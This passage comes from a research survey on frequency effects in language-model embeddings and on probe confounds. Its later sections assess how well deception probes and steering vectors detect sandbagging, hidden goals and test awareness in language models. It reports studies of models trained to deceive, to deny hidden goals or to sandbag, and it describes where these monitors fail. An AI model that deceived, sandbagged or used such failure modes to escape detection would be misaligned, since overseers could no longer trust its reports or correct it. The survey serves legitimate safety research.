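Using separate input and output matrices doesn't remove frequency information either. *PromptBERT* (2022) compared two BERT-like models that differed only in whether they shared one matrix, and found a strong frequency bias in the shared matrix and in the separate output matrix. It attributes most of the bias in input embeddings to updates from the output side. But the 20-model analysis also recovered frequency from separate input matrices, sometimes better than from the output ones.

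In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models on text from the same collection and measured the effective rank of each output matrix, meaning how many of its dimensions it uses. Larger training batches consistently raised the effective rank, and weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights) lowered it. Since the text came from one source, word frequencies can't explain these differences on their own. Models with higher effective rank tended to predict better, but models of one size with nearly the same loss had ranks from 40 to 80 on a 100-point scale. The researchers conclude that the geometry mainly reflects training choices and is a poor guide to performance.

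Their largest model had only 75 million parameters outside its embeddings, but large models also vary widely in anisotropy. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) measured six and found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was about 60 times as anisotropic as the next highest. Word frequencies are highly skewed in any large collection of text, so they are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Why a model needs a frequency direction

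The dot products in word2vec approximate PMI minus a constant, so they don't need to include a word's own frequency. A language model's do. As Li and colleagues explain, the score for a token y in context x is approximately

λ(x)ᵀγ(y) ≈ PMI(x, y) + ln P(y) + a constant for the context.

If one token is 10,000 times as common as another, its score has to start 9.2 points higher. A simple way to do this is to give every hidden state the same component a along some direction u, and each token y the coordinate ln P(y)/a along u. This adds ln P(y) to their dot product. The coordinate also affects the cosine similarity of every pair of tokens, even those with unrelated meanings.

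In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) found a direction like this in BERT and GPT-2. Just before predicting, these models add a fixed vector b to the hidden state. In GPT-2 small, the dot product of b with a token's embedding correlated at 0.78 with the token's frequency. Removing b made common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely, and raised perplexity from 19.4 to 65.9. In the largest GPT-2, perplexity rose only from 11.4 to 12.1, so larger models seem to handle frequency mostly by other means.

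Kobayashi and colleagues also removed the direction of b from BERT-base's embeddings, which lowered the average cosine similarity between random tokens from 0.15 to 0.09. This single frequency direction therefore accounts for about 40% of the tokens' apparent similarity in that model.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons in the last layer that raise or lower each token's score in proportion to its log frequency. When a model is unsure what comes next, its predictions move closer to the overall frequencies of tokens, which are a sensible default. The neurons move predictions towards or away from these frequencies.

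A few dimensions of the hidden states matter far more than the rest. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) studied two of BERT's 768 dimensions that have unusually large weights. Setting these weights to zero changed only 48 of BERT's 110 million parameters, but it lowered accuracy on a language-understanding test from 84.5% to 58.4%. Disabling two random dimensions had no effect. The size of the hidden states in both outlier dimensions correlated with token frequency, though in different layers for each dimension. With the outlier dimensions disabled, BERT predicted common tokens more often and rare ones less often, so these dimensions do more than boost common words.

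The evidence is a correlation, so the title's "driven by frequency" is too strong. According to *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023), another team attributed the outliers to the vectors that encode each token's position, because a model trained without those vectors had no outliers. That model also predicted text much worse, and no one has confirmed the explanation.

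### Common words can look too different

Although anisotropy makes words look too similar, cosine similarity can still underestimate how similar two uses of a frequent word are. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, used pairs of sentences containing the same word, such as "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". Experts had labeled whether the word had the same meaning in both. The team predicted that it did if the cosine similarity between BERT's hidden states for the two uses exceeded 0.8. Among the most frequent tenth of examples, experts had labeled 54% of pairs as having the same meaning, but only 25% exceeded the threshold.

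The effect remained after Zhou and colleagues accounted for the number of senses each word has, which is often higher for common words. A more likely cause is that a common word's hidden states vary more from one context to another. For each of 39,621 words, they measured the smallest sphere containing the hidden states from ten occurrences. The sphere's radius had a correlation of 0.62 with log frequency.

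Frequency alone explained only 13–14% of the variation in cosine similarity. Adding it to a regression that predicted human similarity ratings raised the explained variation only from 44.3% to 44.6%. A simple correction for frequency therefore doesn't solve the problem. Frequency can also confound probes if the words on one side of a concept are more common than those on the other.

### What the remedies discard

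Mu and Viswanath proposed the simplest remedy, subtracting the mean vector and deleting the few strongest directions, about one for every hundred dimensions. This improved agreement with human similarity ratings by an average of 1.7 points out of 100 across seven tests. GloVe's score rose from 46 to 52 on a test of rare words but fell from 77 to 74 on another test. Accuracy on analogies rose by only 0.4%, probably because subtracting "man" from "king" already cancels much of what the two vectors share. The method discards everything in the deleted directions, including any meaning that correlates with frequency.

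Other remedies change the training. Gao and colleagues add a penalty on the average cosine similarity, which spreads out all the embeddings, including pairs that should be close. Gong and colleagues target frequency directly. They train a second network to tell rare words from common ones, and adjust the embeddings to make that harder. Their method also improved language modeling and translation, presumably because the rest of the network could still account for frequency.

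A third approach reshapes the finished vectors without deleting any directions. Li and colleagues trained a reversible network to map BERT's sentence vectors onto an evenly spread cloud. Across seven tests, agreement with human ratings of sentence similarity improved by an average of about 8 points for BERT-large and 6 for BERT-base, although BERT-base did slightly worse on one test. The mapping loses no information, but it changes the distances between sentences.

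Whitening does something similar with a single matrix. It subtracts the mean μ and rescales the space so that every direction has the same variance:

z = C^(−1/2) (v − μ),

where C is the covariance matrix of the vectors. Ordinary whitening counts each token in the vocabulary once, so the many rare tokens largely determine μ and C. In 2024 Sho Yokoi and colleagues proposed weighting each token by its frequency pᵢ instead:

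μ = Σ pᵢvᵢ,  C = Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − μ)(vᵢ − μ)ᵀ.

Suppose nine rare tokens sit at 0 on some axis, and one common token, which makes up 90% of the text, sits at 10. The ordinary mean is 1, far from where most of the text lies, and the mean weighted by frequency is 9.

Both kinds of whitening discard the relative strength of directions, which can carry meaning. For example, the broad distinctions that Nava and Wyart studied, such as plant versus animal, would no longer stand out from narrow ones. Whitening also amplifies weak directions that may be mostly noise.

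## When does a probe read frequency instead of the concept?

A probe can score well by reading word frequency whenever a concept's positive examples are more common in text than its negative ones. In word embeddings, differences in frequency can reverse a standard measure of gender bias. The evidence from large language models is more mixed. Probes for false answers seem to detect unfamiliar subjects more than falsehood. Probes that place cities on a map get much of their accuracy, though probably not all of it, from ordinary word associations. Several easy controls help separate these explanations, but the best-known one doesn't control for frequency.

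### How frequency can pass for a concept

Suppose a probe has to tell capitals from other cities. Writers mention capitals more often, so 80% of the capitals in the test lie above the median frequency, compared with 20% of the other cities. A rule that labels every city above the median a capital would then score 80% without any information about government. A probe can easily learn a similar rule, because many models have a direction in their embedding space that correlates at about 0.9 with log frequency. If log frequency and position along that direction both follow a bell curve, a probe that used only that direction would still score about 71%.

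Choosing capitals and other cities that are equally common prevents a probe from using frequency to tell them apart, but two problems remain. The hidden states of rare names may be noisier, so a probe for a real feature could work well on Paris and badly on Ouagadougou. Its average score would then depend on how many rare names the test includes. A probe can also succeed by detecting that a name usually appears near words such as "embassy" and "parliament". These associations are real information about capitals, but the probe's success would be weak evidence for a richer structure such as an internal map.

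### Rare verbs are harder to read

The best evidence that frequency affects how well a model encodes a feature comes from research on grammar. In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) trained BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia text and controlled how often 60 verbs appeared. The singular and plural forms of each verb appeared once each in one model's training data, three times each in the next model's, and so on up to 10,000 times each. Because both forms were equally common, frequency couldn't be used to tell singular from plural.

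The team trained a non-linear probe on about 330 other verbs to tell singular from plural forms, then tested it on the 60 verbs. The probe made fewer errors on verbs that had appeared more often, and BERT seemed to need 10 to 100 examples to learn whether a form was singular or plural. A second probe, which classified the sentence's subject as singular or plural, was equally accurate at every verb frequency. The two probes' combined errors came close to BERT's error rate when it chose verb forms. BERT had apparently learned the rule of agreement but couldn't apply it to verbs it had misclassified. More frequent verbs also appeared in more varied sentences, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of repetition from that of variety.

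A probe can also overstate what a model does with the information it encodes. When Wei and colleagues made one form of a verb much more common than the other in the training data, BERT tended to choose the common form even where the rare one was correct. The probe's errors showed no such trend.

### Bias scores that depend on word counts

Social scientists often use word embeddings to measure stereotypes in text. A simple score for the gender association of a word x is

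cos(x, she) − cos(x, he),

which is positive if x is more similar to "she". Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, tested whether word counts distort such scores. They first shuffled all the words in English Wikipedia and trained word2vec, GloVe and fastText embeddings on the result. Shuffling keeps each word's frequency but makes its neighbors random, so all pairs of words should be about equally similar. But frequent words came out as highly similar to one another, and similarity depended on frequency in all 78 combinations of training settings.

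They then returned to the normal text and deleted random sentences containing "he", which reduced the word's count from about 12 million to as few as 10,000. The remaining sentences were a random sample of the originals, so the scores should have stayed about the same. With GloVe, however, once "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" scored as more male than "wrestler". Frequent words had moved towards whichever pronoun was more frequent, and rare words towards the other. Scores for ethnicity and wealth behaved similarly.

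"He" is more than three times as common as "she" in Wikipedia, so this distortion affects ordinary text too. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) found that gender bias scores from word2vec and GloVe tend to make frequent words look male, and can show bias even in shuffled text, where none exists.

### Falsehood or unfamiliarity?

Some researchers train probes to detect when a language model is giving a false answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) argues that the hidden states mainly show whether the model is recalling something about the subject, which can happen whether the answer is right or wrong. For example, a model that wrongly says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is using a real association, because text often mentions the two together, while a model that gives a birthplace for someone it knows nothing about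 is guessing.

To separate the two kinds of error, the team asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B about 12,000 factual questions, then blocked information from passing from the subject's name to the point where the model answers. If this changed the prediction more than it did for the average correct answer, they classed the error as an association, and otherwise as a guess. In LLaMA, detectors told guesses from correct answers with an AUC of 0.86–0.93, where AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one. For associations, the AUC was only 0.48–0.69, where 0.5 is chance. The low AUC for associations is partly due to the team defining them by their resemblance to correct answers, but the two also looked similar in tests on other parts of the network.

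Popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, was strongly related to the type of answer:

| Subject's popularity | Correct | Wrong, by association | Wrong, by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest | 52% | 14% | 34% |

If a test set contained equal numbers of subjects from these two groups, a rule that accepted only answers about popular subjects would accept 91% of the correct answers and reject 66% of the wrong ones, without looking at the model. A truth probe should therefore have to beat this rule and also work among subjects of similar popularity.

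Popularity doesn't explain every failure. Some false answers are hard to detect because the model gives them consistently. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) tested whether popularity could identify these answers on PopQA and found that it could not (AUC 0.41).

Recognizing a name is also different from knowing facts about it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of Polish language models, found that models recognize names long before they reliably know facts about them. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) proposes a test for what a probe of this recognition detects. If the probe's score reflects exposure, it should start at the level for invented names and rise steadily with the logarithm of a name's popularity.

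### Do language models contain maps?

The largest dispute about what a probe reads concerns place and time. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures. They trained linear probes to predict each place's coordinates and each person's year of death from the hidden state of the name's last token. On held-out names, R² was 0.88–0.91 for coordinates and 0.79–0.84 for years. They concluded that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model".

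In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the analysis with static word embeddings, representing each name by the average of its words' vectors. These vectors are the same in every context, but they predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50–0.59 and years with an R² of 0.42–0.57. Places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions, so the words around their names are similar.

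Averaged word vectors also don't distinguish between different places called Paris or different people called Churchill. Barenholtz therefore tried Wikipedia2Vec, which gives every Wikipedia article its own fixed vector based on the words around links to it. The table compares the methods on names that have such a vector.

| Representation | Latitude / longitude, R² | Typical error | Order within country (latitude) | Year of death, R² |
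|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 | 0.82 |

The fourth column shows the correlation between predicted and true latitude after subtracting each country's average. It is low for every method, and Barenholtz concludes that the language models do better mostly because they assign places to the right country and people to the right century. Predicting the average position of the places in each country would give an R² of 0.96. The article vectors have an unfair advantage because they come with the correct identity of each place, which a language model has to work out from the name. Pythia's typical error is still half that of the article vectors, with about the same R².

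The best reply to Barenholtz is that Llama-2 seems to encode some finer geography that these static word vectors don't account for, as one of the paper's own tests suggests. Position within a country contributes so little to R² that a probe gains little by learning it. When Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's hidden states that a country label could predict, a new probe ordered places within their countries better than the original had, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Removing the remaining information shared with static vectors lowered the correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39.

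Gurnee and Tegmark also reported results that country labels can't explain. For places within the United States, R² was 0.80–0.86, and within New York City it was 0.22–0.36. Knowing the state could account for much of the US result. Barenholtz didn't test these datasets, so we don't know how well static vectors would do on them.

Gurnee and Tegmark had already tested the objection about countries by training probes with one country left out each time. The probes tended to place the missing country in the right direction from the center of the map but at the wrong distance. They called this "weak evidence" that the model itself represents position. Barenholtz ran a harder test by leaving out whole continents, and every method did worse than guessing the average position of the missing places. For missing periods of history, Llama-2 did slightly better than guessing the average (R² of 0.19),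 while the static vectors did worse.

Gurnee and Tegmark also changed the activity of single neurons. Fixing one "time neuron" at different values changed the decade that Llama-2 predicted for a song, a film and a book. Switching off one "space neuron" made the model worse at predicting "Europe" after a phrase such as "one of the tallest active volcanoes in". These results show that the neurons affect predictions, and no comparison with static vectors can refute that. But a neuron that represented only "European" would have the same effect as a neuron that was part of a map.

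Other experiments have used positions described in the prompt, such as "The cup is above the table." Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, found that linear probes could identify such relations almost perfectly in Llama 3.2. They also report that the model uses the directions the probes found. However, the prompt contains the word "above", so a probe could identify the relation even if the model didn't represent the scene, and the result provides little evidence about geography.

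Barenholtz found similar overlaps for inner states. Valen Tagliabue and colleagues had identified a direction for pain in 25 language models, which separated painful situations from others with an AUC of 0.91–1.00. Averaged word vectors reached 0.85–0.88 on the same sentences, but only 0.66–0.71 when separating pain from intense positive experiences, which the language models' directions could do. Static vectors also identified emotions in stories whose writer was told never to name the emotion, an instruction that still allowed the words that usually appear around its name.

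### Does the number line follow the numbers' frequencies?

Language models represent small numbers farther apart than large ones. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) compared this to the roughly logarithmic scale on which people perceive numbers. One explanation is that small numbers are more common in text, and a system with limited capacity should represent common values most precisely.

Frequency could also produce the appearance of a number line without any representation of size. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, counted 6 million integers in web text and found that the count of a number N falls roughly in proportion to N^(−0.77). Taking logarithms gives

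ln count(N) ≈ constant − 0.77 ln N,

so log frequency is close to a straight-line function of log size. A direction for one would look like a direction for the other.

Cacioli tested whether frequency alone produces the number line by choosing 26 nouns with frequencies similar to those of the study's 26 numbers. If it did, the nouns should have formed a line too. But the distances between nouns correlated with their meanings (0.41–0.66) and only weakly with their frequencies (0.04–0.17). The number line is therefore probably not just a frequency scale, at least in the hidden states of later layers. Zhou, Fu and colleagues state in *FoNE* that the embeddings of number tokens mainly reflect frequency, so stored embeddings may differ.

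Frequency might still determine how compressed the number line is. Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues, in *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, counted the integers from 0 to 10,000 in four training corpora and measured the number lines of nine models trained on them. Models had less compressed lines, and were better at identifying the larger of two numbers, when large numbers were relatively more common in their training data. But four corpora provide only four frequency distributions, and the corpora differ in many other ways. Training the same model on texts with different number frequencies would be a better test.

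### What each control rules out

The simplest safeguard is a frequency-only baseline, a classifier whose only input is the logarithm of each item's count. It would score 80% in the example with capitals, so a probe that scored 82% would barely improve on it. The baseline shows how much of a probe's accuracy frequency could explain, but a probe with the same score might still be reading the concept.

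Matching each positive example with an equally frequent negative one removes the correlation between label and frequency. It doesn't balance other properties that correlate with frequency, such as the number of tokens in a name, and it may leave few examples of a rare concept. Another approach is to train a probe on common items and test it on rare ones, or to score it separately within narrow frequency bands. A probe that reads only frequency should do little better than chance within a band, because frequency barely varies there. If a probe fails only on rare items, the cause may instead be that the model encoded those items poorly.

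Control tasks address a different problem, which is that a probe may memorize individual words. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the kind of random-label test that Wang and colleagues later used on Pythia. Their paper, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, calls the gap between accuracy on real and random labels selectivity. On the hidden states of ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2% on real labels and 71.2% on random ones. A non-linear probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its accuracy on real labels was much weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

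This control doesn't detect a probe that reads frequency, because random labels have no relation to frequency. A probe that could read only frequency would score 80% on the capitals and about 50% on random labels, so its selectivity would be higher than that of the linear probe for parts of speech. Shuffling the real labels only among items of similar frequency fixes this, because a probe that reads only frequency then does equally well on both tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this design to control for a hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning. In its main results, all 50 probes do better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

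Researchers also disagree about what low selectivity means. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task doesn't resemble real language, because it gives "love" one fixed label although the word can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that looked the least selective by this measure and the most selective by another.

Regressing frequency out means predicting each hidden state from log frequency and keeping only the remainder. To see the effect in the example, let y be +1 for capitals and −1 for other cities, and let f be +1 for frequent names and −1 for rare ones. With equal numbers of both kinds of city, the average of y·f is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A coordinate that contains only f disappears completely. One that contains y becomes

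y − 0.6f,

which is ±0.4 for frequent capitals and other rare cities, and ±1.6 for the exceptions. The sign is still right in every case, so the concept survives, but most items have lost 60% of their signal and noise can hide it more easily. A weak probe after this correction therefore doesn't prove that the original was reading frequency. The method also leaves any non-linear trace of frequency in place.

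A static-embedding baseline shows whether a probe's success requires any processing of context. If static embeddings do as well, the probe's score isn't evidence of a richer representation, although the model may still have one. Barenholtz recommends reporting this baseline for every probe and asking what kind of advantage the language model has over it. The most informative items are those whose words suggest the wrong answer, such as a place whose name sounds like it belongs to another country.

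Only an intervention tests whether the model uses what the probe found. In Cacioli's study, the number line was clearest in the later layers, but changing hidden states along it in a late layer affected the model's number comparisons only 1.2 times as much as random changes did, compared with 4.1 times in an early layer. Random directions are also too weak a control for frequency, because changing hidden states along a frequency direction can itself change the model's predictions. A better test would change hidden states by the same amount along the concept direction and along a frequency direction, and check that only the concept direction changes the answer as intended.

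## How reliable are probes and steering vectors for safety-relevant concepts that text rarely discusses?

Probes and steering vectors often fail on safety-relevant concepts, but there is little evidence that rarity is the reason. Steering is unreliable for many behaviors, including familiar ones. Deception probes often fail because they were trained on one kind of lie and then applied to another. However, few studies have tested whether these tools work less well for concepts that appear less often in the training text, so rarity could still be part of the problem.

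### Why rarity might matter

Developers would like to detect when a model hides its goals, knows it is being tested, or underperforms on purpose (sandbagging). Probes and steering vectors usually assume that a model encodes a concept as a linear direction, which models tend to do for concepts they have seen often. Web text may seldom discuss the behaviors developers want to detect, especially in AI systems, so these tools could fail on the concepts that matter most for safety.

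The thresholds in this argument, 1,000 to 4,000 joint mentions, come from factual relations in three models. Separating honest statements from dishonest ones should be easier than naming one capital out of hundreds, so we can't use these thresholds to estimate how many documents about sandbagging a model needs.

A rare concept may also be a combination of common ones. Novels, court reports and political news often describe people who lie, hide their motives or lose a match on purpose. A model could represent an AI that hides its goals by combining directions for such behavior with one for AI. The co-occurrence theories allow this, since a rare word can be represented along directions that common words have established.

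Text about AI isn't especially rare, either. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) used a list of terms to find documents about AI or about menacing non-human minds such as HAL 9000, and flagged 9.3% of its pretraining data. Most of that text probably has nothing to do with sandbagging, so the figure is only a loose upper limit on how much text discusses it. Chat training adds more exposure, and chat models have a usable refusal direction even when an SAE trained on general text misses it. Counts from an old web corpus also leave out everything people have written about AI since.

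### The closest thing to a direct test

A direct test would be to count how often various behaviors appear in a model's training data, then check whether probes and steering vectors work better for the common ones. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. At 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, they looked for steering vectors for four traits: evil, impoliteness, humor and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts).

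At each checkpoint, the model continued short texts about a character named Alex, who finds a neighbor's wallet, for example. One version described Alex as harmful and the other as harmless. A second model scored the continuations, and the team kept only coherent ones that showed the intended trait. The steering vector v is the average hidden state for the harmful Alex minus the average for the harmless one. The team added it to each hidden state h at a strength proportional to μ, the average length of the hidden states at that layer:

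h ← h + c μ v / ‖v‖.

The vector for evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, or roughly 0.2% of pretraining, while the one for humor barely worked even at the end. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute this order to how common and how simple each trait is in the training text, and describe evil as "shallow and ubiquitous online". This explanation fits the worry about rarity, but it is an interpretation, and they leave to future work the question of which parts of the data produce the vectors. Four traits are too few to separate the effect of how common a trait is from the effect of how simple it is. The order also differs between models. Apertus-8B was easier to steer towards humor, although it rarely produced funny text when prompted until late in training.

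These results look very different from those for the Crystal model, which researchers couldn't steer towards anger until two thirds of the way through training. One likely reason is that they used the same steering strength at every checkpoint, whereas Moskvoretskii and colleagues adjusted it to the size of the hidden states.

The early success with evil is only partly reassuring. Vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished chat model, so the direction persisted through later training. But villains are among the most common character types in fiction, so this success is weak evidence about concepts that text rarely discusses, such as sandbagging.

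### Adding and removing text about AI

Tice and colleagues varied the training text about AI directly, training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For one model, they removed the flagged text about AI and replaced it with repeats of the remaining documents. For two others, they kept all the text and added machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behave badly in one model's added documents and well in the other's.

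They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, such as designing a successor that is loyal to its developers or one that secretly preserves the model's own values. The added documents, about 2,800 per scenario, covered the scenarios drawn from articles but not those drawn from textbooks.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
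|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI changed the models' choices almost as much in scenarios the documents didn't cover as in those they did. The models seem to have learned something general about how AI systems act, so counting only the documents about one narrow behavior would understate the models' relevant exposure. The examples of badly behaved AI had a much smaller effect, which didn't carry over to the textbook scenarios.

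However, these results are about behavior, not representations. A model can pick the better of two written options without having a direction for deception or sandbagging, and it can still choose honestly if it has a clear direction for deception.

In one study, all the models went through the same chat training, and the one that had seen extra documents about misaligned AI then made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on unfiltered data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for later training to target, as an earlier study had found. If that is right, removing all text about AI misbehavior could improve a model's choices while making its remaining misbehavior harder to find. The models are public, so researchers could check this by training the same probes on each.

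### When steering goes the wrong way

The best-known evidence that steering vectors can be unreliable comes from Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They tested two chat models on multiple-choice questions about 40 behaviors. For each behavior, they took the difference between the model's hidden states for the answer that shows the behavior and the answer that lacks it, then averaged these differences across questions to get a steering vector. For several behaviors, the vector pushed the model in the wrong direction on almost half of the questions.

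Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the test on 36 behaviors with Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviors.

Part of the problem comes from the answer format. For some behaviors, steering worked better when the target answer was labeled "A", and for others when it was labeled "B", even though the examples were balanced. Tan and colleagues also suggest that some datasets may be too small or of poor quality, that some behaviors may not be linear, and that one label may cover several behaviors. They don't test frequency, and two of their examples don't fit well with the worry that steering is less reliable for rarely discussed concepts. Steering worked well for corrigibility, an AI's willingness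 to let people change its goals, which mostly specialists discuss, but poorly for preferring a small reward now to a larger one later, which is familiar from everyday life.

Roughly the same behaviors were easy or hard to steer in both models. A shared cause in web text could explain this, but so could the questions, which were the same for both models.

Braun and colleagues found that steering works better when the differences it averages point in similar directions. Suppose each difference has length 1 and the average cosine similarity between pairs is ρ. With n examples, the differences then have an average cosine similarity to their own mean of

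√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With 250 examples and a ρ of 0.25, the cosine similarity between the steering vector and each example's difference vector is about 0.5, a moderate fit. If the differences are unrelated (ρ = 0), it is only 0.06. But with five unrelated examples it is 0.45, so a vector from a handful of examples can look coherent even when the examples share no direction. This matters for rare behaviors because good examples of them may be scarce.

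They also found that steering works better when the two sets of hidden states are well separated along the steering vector. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) starts from the same hypothesis. Braun (2025) extends the work in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, and concludes that a single added vector is often too simple to capture the intended behavior.

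*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that a useful vector often exists but takes a long search to find. Braun and colleagues used one layer for every behavior, whereas Robertson and colleagues searched over layers and strengths for 20 concepts in three models. The best layer varied between concepts and tended to be one where the differences agreed. Searching only the 15 layers with the most agreement got near the best result in 8.2 trials on average, down from 13.7.

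Some concepts remained difficult to steer even after a long search. For these, different prompts gave similar directions when the question was the same, but the direction changed from one question to the next. Robertson and colleagues measure this by dividing the agreement between directions within questions by the overall agreement. Concepts with a higher ratio tended to have a worse best steering result, although the correlation was moderate (−0.46). Many failures therefore seem to come from a bad choice of layer or strength, and others from a concept having no single direction.

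### Does the direction lead to the right word?

Steering also depends on whether the added direction points towards the right words. Billa (2026) tested this in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* with the logit lens, which applies the model's last step directly to a hidden state from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. The score is the share of prompts for which the correct next word ranks first.

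Across 24 pairs of concepts and five models, the highest score across layers had a rank correlation of 0.86–0.91 with how well steering worked. The score for continents reached 0.70, and steering raised the probability of the target word by 77 percentage points in Llama-8B. Concepts related to parity (whether a number is odd or even) mostly scored below 0.05, and steering changed the probability by less than 1 percentage point. Steering also failed in one parity test that scored 0.27, so a higher score doesn't guarantee that steering will work. In another test, a trained probe was over 93% accurate at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect.

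Rarity is unlikely to explain the parity result, since "odd" and "even" are common words. Model size also matters when exposure stays the same. The Pythia models all trained on the same text, but Billa could steer 5 of 23 concepts in the smallest one tested and 9 in the largest. Rarity could still make the differences between examples less consistent or weaken a concept's link to the right words, but the steering studies don't measure rarity.

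### One probe for many kinds of lie

Deception probes are a better test of whether a missing direction is the problem, because researchers can compare a probe trained on other data with one trained on the target data. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with Gemma 2 9B in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. To train a probe, they told the model to be either honest or deceptive, then gave it the same factual sentences in both cases. They left out the end of each sentence so the probe couldn't just learn whether the sentence was true.

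They then tested the probes on ten collections of honest and deceptive answers. The standard instructions gave an average AUC of 0.689, and the best single alternative gave 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each collection from those aimed at specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment, raised the average to 0.797. The last figure is optimistic because the team chose the probes after seeing the results, and with 23 sets of instructions to choose from, some will do well by luck.

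On sandbagging, the standard probe scored 0.518, close to guessing, and the best targeted probe scored 0.657. When the team trained probes on part of each collection and tested them on the rest, the AUC was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten. So the hidden states did contain a linear signal in most cases, even though low scores like those on sandbagging could also come from a missing direction. The probes trained on simple facts had learned a different signal. The signal within a collection may not be deception, because a probe trained and tested on one collection can pick up quirks of its wording.

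If the difficulty is that probes transfer poorly, directions based on familiar ideas should help. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had two Llama models play deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact checker. They found the three main directions along which hidden states differed between roles, then trained probes only on positions along those directions. These probes usually worked better on new kinds of deception than probes trained on the full hidden states, though some did worse on the kind they were trained on. This supports the idea that models build unusual behaviors from common ones, although both models were small.

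### Hidden goals that no web page mentions

Later probes do better with more varied training data. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses about 163,000 conversations of 28 kinds, labeled by whether the model says something it believes to be false. In the main test, the probes were still improving after training on nearly all of the data. These conversations train only the probe, so researchers can add more without retraining the language model.

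Their most relevant test used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. One version's goal was to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs. The probe had to distinguish false denials from honest denials of goals the model didn't have. Its AUC was 90.4–99.7% for five of the eight versions and 81% and 83% for two others.

Since Bird Labs is fictional, the model can't have learned this goal from ordinary web text. The probe needed only some sign that the model was saying something it believed to be false, not a direction for the goal. This is the strongest evidence here that a tool can detect a very rare concept through a common one. But the probe is a small transformer, so its scores aren't evidence of a linear direction. It also had no clear advantage over asking the model whether it had answered truthfully and comparing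 the probabilities of "yes" and "no", with median AUCs of 90.8% for the probe and 91.3% for the question.

The eighth version, trained to sandbag on math, was the exception, with an AUC of 63%. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not have believed it had this goal when it denied having it. The AUC rose to 93% when the conversation already included an example of the sandbagging, which supports this explanation. So the one clear failure was on a concept from the original list of worries, but it was probably due to what the model believed in that context.

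Lie detectors don't solve the problem of test awareness, because a model can know it is being tested without saying anything false. Mahadik and Skapars think their method might extend to test awareness, but say it is unclear how to find the right directions for an arbitrary concept. Deception has obvious opposing characters, such as spin doctors and fact checkers, but there is no equally obvious pair for knowing and not knowing that one is being tested.

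### Checks before relying on a probe or steering vector

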